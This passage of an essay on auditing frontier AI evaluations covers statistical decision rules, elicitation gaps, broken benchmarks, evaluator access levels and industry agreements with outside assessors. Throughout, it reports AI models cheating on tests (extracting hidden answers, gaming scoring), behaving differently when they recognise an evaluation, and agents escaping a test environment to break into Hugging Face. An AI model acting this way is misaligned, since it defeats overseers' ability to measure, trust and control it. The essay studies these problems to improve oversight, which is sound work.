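| 84 of 400, unrelated tasks, after better elicitation | 21% | 400 | 24.5% | No |

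The verdict in the third row is sensitive to the correlation. The claim would pass at 0.25 instead of 0.3, so the rule must specify how evaluators will estimate the correlation from the results. Otherwise, the developer can pick the value it prefers. Adding more variations to each family doesn't help much. At a score of 14%, doubling every family to 20 tasks would mean writing 400 more tasks, and the claim would still narrowly fail. Adding five new families, or 50 tasks, would be enough for it to pass.

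Repeated runs can mislead in the same way. Five runs of the same 100 tasks form 100 families of five results, so an evaluator who puts n = 500 into the formula will get a bound that is far too low.

### Trying harder

The calculations so far account only for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts. The model may also be able to do better than the 14% the evaluators managed to get out of it. The difference between what it can do and what they got out of it is the elicitation gap.

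Suppose the evaluators allow ten attempts instead of one and supply better tools, and the score rises by half, from 14% to 21%. The model is now over the 20% limit. A larger test would not help, because no number of tasks can bring the upper bound on a 21% score below 20%. Sampling error can raise or lower a score, but too little effort by the evaluators nearly always makes the model look weaker than it is.

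Evaluators who suspect a gap between the measured score and what a determined intruder could get from the model can widen the guard band. If they think the intruder might reach 1.5 times the measured score, they can divide the 20% limit by 1.5 and require the upper bound to be under 13.3%. The model would then have to solve no more than 7 of 100 tasks, or 42 of 400 unrelated ones. The factor of 1.5 is hard to establish. The evaluators could estimate it by spending several more weeks of effort on a small separate set of tasks and measuring how far the score moves. An auditor can check that they did this, although an intruder with a year to spend may still do better.

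Refusals are an easily missed part of the gap between a score and a verdict. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that flag risky requests. When this happened in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the programming interface, the evaluator got a refusal and had to choose between retrying with Opus 4.8 and scoring a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some evaluators chose a "pure" score and others a "practical" one.

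Either choice is defensible for measuring how useful the product is. But the fictional developer needs a score with the safeguards off, because it is deciding whether to add any.

### Three time horizons for one model

OpenAI asked the nonprofit METR to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

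| How METR scored a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is obviously right. Scoring it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Discarding such attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the upper end of its interval is more than five working years. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

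METR had set a rule in advance, and the rule produced a credible-looking figure of 11.3 hours. METR still told readers that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. I think this was the right decision, and that it shows a decision rule can't settle everything. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers uncertainty within one way of scoring, but doesn't account for whether that way is right.

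The fictional developer could have the same trouble if its model solved 14 of 100 tasks properly and eight more by finding an answer file left on the test machine. The score could be 14 of 100, 14 of 92 (about 15%) or 22 of 100, depending on whether those eight count as failures, are excluded or count as successes. For intrusion tasks, 22 is defensible because much of what intruders do is find unprotected files. Whoever writes the rule should say beforehand which kinds of cheating count as solving a task.

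The choice also affects some models much more than others. Gray Swan, an AI safety testing startup, measured how often models gamed the scoring in 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

### When the test itself is wrong

A decision rule also depends on each task working. In 2026, two of the best-known benchmarks turned out to contain many broken tasks.

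SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark built from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation. In that audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of the public tasks), while experienced engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%).

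The faults were of four kinds:

- tests that insist on details the instructions never mention
- instructions that leave out something the hidden tests check
- tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes
- instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour

Most of these make a model look weaker than it is, but lax tests make it look stronger. The errors may partly cancel out, but the totals look odd. The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Lax tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all of these passes. Models may have guessed correctly on the rest, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Some models may also have known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports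 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after it caught models copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, did no better. In May, Epoch AI, the research group behind it, said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

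So a researcher comparing two models with the faulty version would mostly have reached the right conclusion, but a regulator using it to enforce a limit might not have. If 30% of the fictional developer's 400 tasks were impossible to solve as written, only 280 would be solvable, and its score of 56 would be exactly 20% rather than 14%.

An auditor can check for broken tasks without redoing the whole benchmark. If a specialist checks 60 randomly chosen tasks and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. At the fault rates in Pro or FrontierMath, the specialist would find the first bad task within minutes. The specialist's judgment is also subject to error, though, as OpenAI's two review paths differed by 49 tasks.

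### Whether it is the right test

A test with no broken tasks may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. Anthropic gave an example in a November 2026 post on safety evaluations. If evaluators judge a model by how often it refuses to discuss suicide, a model that turns away everyone in distress gets an excellent score. Anthropic considers that a failure because those people needed help (Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The post also warns that seemingly minor choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice, can change scores.

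For the intrusion test, the auditor would ask what a real break-in involves that the tasks leave out. Perhaps each task gives the model one machine with one known weakness, while a company's network has hundreds of machines and someone watching for alarms. The score would then overstate the danger. But real intruders can also buy stolen passwords, which the test doesn't allow, and that would make the score understate the danger. The auditor can't use statistics to settle which difference matters more, so they need an intrusion specialist. The developer needs a written argument connecting a score of 20% on this test to the harm the limit is supposed to prevent.

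Developers are starting to let outsiders look into this. In November, the AI research group Transluce described a six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave more carefully than usual, as a person does in a driving test. Measured rates of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, have gone up. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model.

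The latest figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. For each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. A judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 also says it suspects a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

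An auditor can't do much with the 43% alone because, as cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The figure doesn't mean that 43% of the results are wrong. If a model knew about every test and behaved the same anyway, its scores would be fine.

The evidence conflicts on whether test awareness makes models look better or worse than they are. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm after researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, which suggests that ordinary tests make models look too good. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports something similar in Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. In one trap that tempted the model to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the author added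 a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found the reverse when it compared six models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). In one evaluation of whether agents respect warnings, the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). References to a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

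The explanation seems to be what the model thinks is being tested. When a model named the correct objective in its reasoning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which called for the opposite behaviour, the rate was 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective greatly improved the results and naming the wrong one greatly worsened them. The evidence is limited, because the study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only roughly. Still, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when, in its reasoning, it treated a request as a test of its ability rather than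 of its limits.

In the intrusion test, the model will probably do its best if the instructions read like a hacking competition, but it may refuse or hold back if they read like a trap. Suppose a safety test is mentioned in the transcripts of 30 of the 86 failures. An auditor should read those 30 first, because if the model could have solved six of them, the score would be 20 and the developer would need the added safeguards.

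Reading transcripts can miss evaluation awareness, however. Anthropic reported that awareness was significant and "not always verbalized" in Mythos 5, an earlier model, and searching the text won't reveal awareness that the reasoning never mentions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore tests separately whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. OpenAI has tried to make tests more lifelike by simulating a model's future deployment, and *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports rates of evaluation awareness close to those in real use. That approach suits behaviour that turns up in ordinary conversations, but it is less useful for break-ins, which most customers never ask for. A realistic test may also become less convincing over time, because OpenAI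 says newer models can spot artificial details that earlier ones missed.

### Resting a verdict on several kinds of evidence

Developers and evaluators can reasonably reply that nobody should base a verdict on one number. METR, for example, dismissed its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

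That conclusion is reasonable, but an auditor would still have to examine each part of it. The benchmark scores came from the company under evaluation. The trend describes models in general, so it would be a poor guide to a model that departed from it. METR's conclusion also concerns the "Critical" threshold, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims that the model does not reach even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's conclusion is consistent with that stronger claim but doesn't prove it.

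Companies combine evidence in a similar way when they judge how a model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with plenty of computing power look for failures. The audits found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Anthropic also uses research into the model's internal workings. The extra evidence can count against the company, as in the system card for Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

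A verdict is hard to audit when nobody has said how the evaluation results combine to produce it. In Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that there is no way to tell what number would have changed it, and calls such judgements "a function of vibes". An auditor could not show that the decision was wrong or confirm that Anthropic had applied a rule.

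To audit a verdict of this kind, an auditor has to check whether each piece of evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. Evidence that would have looked the same doesn't count for much. The auditor also has to check whether the pieces of evidence are independent, because three tests marked by the same AI model can all miss the same problems.

The verdict also depends on how many tests a model must pass. For example, a developer might run three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that is exactly at the limit. If the model needs to pass only one, the chance of a wrong pass rises to about 14%. If it has to pass all three, that chance is tiny, but many harmless models will fail. Either rule can be sensible, but the developer has to choose one before seeing the results, or it could choose whichever gives the verdict it wants.

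The fictional developer could write a workable rule in one paragraph. If the upper bound is under 20%, the model passes. If it is between 20% and 25%, two outside specialists get two weeks with the model with its safeguards off, and it passes only if neither can use it to break into a test network that the developer has not used before. Above 25%, the developer turns the safeguards on. The specialists would still have to use their judgement, but the auditor would know when the developer had to call them in and which finding would decide whether the model passed.

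## What auditors are allowed to see

The two specialists in that rule would need a version of the model that customers never get, with its safeguards off, and would need to know that it was otherwise the same model. Only the developer can provide both, so outside checks depend on what the developer agrees to show.

### From queries to staff interviews

Query access is the ability to send prompts to a model and read its answers, usually through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. Any paying customer has this access. An auditor with query access could rerun the fictional developer's 100 network-intrusion tasks and compare the result with the reported 14.

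Good testers can find a lot this way. In 2025 the American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access had already helped the team understand how the system was built. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

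Ordinary queries leave two gaps for the 14, though. The public model may refuse tasks it could solve, and the auditor can't tell whether the developer tested the same checkpoint. A developer can narrow the first gap by providing special versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the full step-by-step reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about its key safety claims. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

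The next kind of access is to the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input). An auditor can fine-tune the weights so that the model stops refusing, and see how far the score rises. The auditor can also check the activations for signs that the model recognised a test even though its reasoning never mentioned one.

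The developer's training data and logs can show whether any of the 100 tasks appeared in training, and whether the developer ran the test four more times without reporting the results. From documents and conversations with staff, auditors can learn why the limit is 20% and who disagreed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

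| Access | What an auditor can establish about the 14 | What stays uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the public model gets about the same score | Whether refusals hid some ability, and which checkpoint the developer tested |
| Queries with safeguards off and full reasoning | How many failures were refusals | Whether the special version is otherwise identical, and whether the model silently held back |
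| Weights and activations | What fine-tuning adds, and signs of hidden test awareness | What the model saw in training, and how earlier runs went |
| Training data and logs | Whether tasks leaked, and whether anyone dropped a run | Why people made their choices, and anything nobody logged |
| Documents and staff | When and why the limit changed, and who objected | Whether the accounts are true, unless records support them |

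### Can more queries make up for less access?

Black-box access lets auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors who can see inside a model can attack it more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly, and that information about its training helps them find the source of a problem and choose better tests.

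A later experiment points to the same conclusion. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only API access did not. But with so few teams, the experiment can't show how much each kind of access contributed, or whether the API team would have succeeded with more time.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, tried to measure this. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied three things:

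- access, from the model's final answer to its internal layers, starting with those nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- compute, which they measured by the size of the probe

They ran every combination 64 times on each of three auditing tasks.

For the first task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. The probe had to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which queries supply.

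The second task was to catch a cheating developer, who receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. The measure was AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A probe given only the final answer scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Adding the logit, the score behind the answer, raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last internal layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

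The third task was lie detection on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.90 without internal layers and 0.98 with one layer. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92. The benefit varied by model. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

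The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model facing a harmful request deliberately chose a wrong answer, the result was close to guessing. More data made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the details of one type of lie.

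So the results support Casper and colleagues when the auditor suspects cheating, but not when the auditor needs only an average. The 14 out of 100 is an average, which suggests that the fictional developer could offer plenty of queries and keep its weights private. That works only if the answers come from the tested model and the model isn't holding back. Checking both conditions means looking for manipulation and deception, where access mattered most.

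The study is a long way from a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks used only five input features, and the language models lied largely because a system prompt told them to. The probes learned from labelled examples, but an auditor of a new model won't have a labelled set of its lies. In many of their charts, Goyal and colleagues also plotted the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look optimistic. They didn't vary access to weights, training data, logs or staff, though they say their method could include these.

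They advise that rules specify a combination of access, data and compute for each type of audit. I think this is right, and it gives negotiators something to trade. If a developer refuses to show activations, the auditor can ask for 30 times as many transcripts and know roughly how much that will help, though the extra transcripts won't help detect substituted answers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

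Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) by how much an auditor has to take on trust. As the level rises, the auditor relies less on information from the company and moves from assessing mainly one system to assessing the whole company. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the amount of work involved.

| Level | Scope | Access | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
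| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | The best that outside testers usually got by early 2026, with much of the information coming from the company | Days to weeks | Limited |
| AAL-2 | The system and company-wide risks | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Probably months | Higher, though a determined company could still mislead |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Enough to test most of the company's assumptions | Probably continuous | High, but not yet feasible |
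| AAL-4 | The same | Enough to expose a deliberate deception | Probably continuous | Can rule out significant deception, but not yet feasible |

They think frontier AI in general should begin at AAL-1, and that the most advanced companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They also want those companies to try out the methods of the two highest levels. At every level, findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards would expire when the developer replaced them.

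The scheme lets readers quickly distinguish four days of testing from four months inside a company, both of which are currently called independent evaluation. But a single number can hide how uneven an audit was. An evaluator might have deep access to one training run and know nothing about the company's security or management. That audit is AAL-1 on scope but may be AAL-2 or higher on access.

Another difficulty is that a higher level might not always mean a better answer. The results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that, for some questions, an auditor with thousands of queries would do as well without internal access as with it. The reply is that the levels rate confidence in a whole company's safety claims, and some of those claims will always involve possible deception.

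The levels are also least useful where people distrust a developer most, because only AAL-4 rules out deception and nobody can yet achieve that level. The 48 people who wrote the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all stand to benefit from more demand for outside assessment. Developers and customers should therefore have a say in the levels too, though that isn't a reason to dismiss them.

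The details of good access also need work. Miles Brundage, the lead author, co-founded the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose staff helped write AEF-1, the voluntary minimum conditions under which SecureBio disclosed its shortened test. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one to settle questions such as when auditors should learn about training processes and whether they should work on company laptops.

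### Why developers hold back

Developers worry first about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with negotiations in October 2026 who said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a sustained period with access to non-public material. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make evaluations harder to staff because the field is small. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

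The concern about secrets is reasonable, since even API access leaks some. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have used it to work out characteristics of commercial models, extract training data and train cheaper imitations. A copy of the weights would be worth far more to a thief than any number of queries, and every extra person or computer with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal them. Some material is also dangerous in itself, such as a model that answers questions about pathogens without refusing.

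However, some information that developers want to keep secret is also evidence for the audit. Suppose the fictional developer has found a training method that makes models much better at network intrusion. The developer wants to keep the method confidential because it is valuable, but it is also the best reason to expect that the next version will solve more than 14 tasks. An auditor who never learns of it could write an accurate report that is out of date within a month.

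### Secure rooms, sealed chips and proofs

The simplest way to show auditors sensitive material is in a secure room on the developer's premises, where a few members of the audit team read it under a strict confidentiality agreement and take away only their conclusions. Financial auditors and companies considering a takeover already work on similar terms. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would have to check the AI's work.

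The equipment for a secure room costs little, but using the room takes a lot of time because nobody can work on the material anywhere else. An evaluator with a handful of staff can't put them all in one company's offices for months. The developer also controls the room, and the auditor may not notice if the developer supplies incomplete files.

Trusted hardware could remove some of this dependence. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't look into, and produce a signed record of exactly which program ran. The developer could load its weights, the auditor could load the secret tasks, and neither would see the other's material. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the sealed mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and larger models and longer texts hardly at all. The auditor still has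 to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken into other sealed designs. Fine-tuning or a search through activations would also need much more preparation than running a fixed list of tasks.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the hash of a file. It can then prove mathematically that an answer came from those weights and a particular input, without revealing the weights. This would directly catch the cheating developer in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

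These proofs take far more computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An intrusion attempt might involve 100 calls to the model, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would need 100,000 proofs. At 15 minutes each, those would take a single machine nearly three years.

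An auditor could instead choose 50 calls at random after the test, and proving them would take about 12 hours. If the developer had substituted answers in a tenth of the calls, the sample would almost certainly include one of them. Neither method can show who changed the limit. Nor can either show that the model the developer committed to is the one it sells, unless customers' answers come with the same proof.

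### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They came from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the breach, as Goyal and colleagues describe.

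The researchers had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report rated well below human researchers for judgement and reliability. One of the three researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). So evaluators can have a lot of access but too few people to use it.

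OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it redacted some of the report. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that not wanting to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. That is a reason to read it with some caution, although they were honest to admit it. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

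The investigation falls between the two lowest levels. The researchers saw internal transcripts that customers can't see, which is more access than AAL-1 usually gives. But they didn't review the company's practices as a whole, and they depended on OpenAI to hand over complete files. The gaps they found are a good argument for AAL-2, since an auditor with direct access to the logs wouldn't have had to ask OpenAI for them.

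### Anthropic's pledge and its first evaluator

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly matched the pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's talks with some of them had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

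Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Faculty will have less freedom to publish than METR would. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, but it said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also said that METR and other nonprofits planned to pilot parts of the arrangement with their own funds.

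Anthropic and Faculty were still working out access and reporting when they announced the partnership, so nobody can yet assign it an assurance level. "Embedded" means that the evaluators work inside Anthropic, but a team there would still be at AAL-1 if it could see only a fixed list of documents.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a drawback, because the laboratories can control it. More than 200 researchers had already signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

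A developer can also refuse a particular tester. Three days before Amodei made his pledge, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

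Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the public has not seen the messages or the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who tells an evaluator too much may break a confidentiality rule and also help the evaluation. Whoever is right, if employees think that talking to an outsider might get them fired, the access in the last row of the first table loses much of its value, because the auditor will hear only from people who have nothing awkward to report.

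All three had been closely involved with the report on Hugging Face, according to the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. In September it had published its own ideas about safety assessments, listing four areas to test and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, settling disputes, conversations with employees and cooling-off periods.

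Apollo Research has the broadest arrangement. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. They will examine four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not tried it in internal use
- any reasoning behind it would be detectable

OpenAI gives Apollo selected models, both released and unreleased, along with training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo can also talk to researchers. OpenAI can still withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, Mother Jones reports.

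Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. These are good terms because readers will at least know that something is missing.

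METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and decide what to look for within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than METR's proposal. In October METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.

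Transluce judges the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests in the six-week project mentioned earlier. It works with selected models, test results and pre-approved staff. Zvi says Transluce won't be able to share findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is right. This may make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire isn't checking a claim on behalf of anyone outside OpenAI.

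Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports who is paying for the four assessments. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that payment to outside testers of its o3 model did not depend on their findings.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | API, safeguards off, raw reasoning | OpenAI approved the post | AAL-1 |
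| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Transcripts, six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Above AAL-1 in access, but with a narrow scope |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Not settled at the announcement | Anthropic may approve reports from new firms | Too early to judge |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Apollo writes; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Approaches AAL-2 |
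| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | OpenAI's general practice is to redact confidential material | AAL-1 in scope, deeper in access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, results, selected models, approved staff | No public findings on internal-only models | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | Publishes some lessons | Not an audit |

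None of the four assessors has the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. They can't read OpenAI's Slack, where employees talk to one another. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally.

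The missing Slack access could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer at the fictional developer posted that the model had solved 22 tasks with a new tool, and a manager replied that nobody should use the tool in the official test. The transcripts of the official run would be complete, and employees might answer truthfully in a scheduled interview without mentioning the tool. An assessor reading the channel would find the exchange in an afternoon. The developer has fair grounds for not opening everything, because employees also write there about their health, colleagues and customers, but it could open the channels that deal with the tests under assessment.

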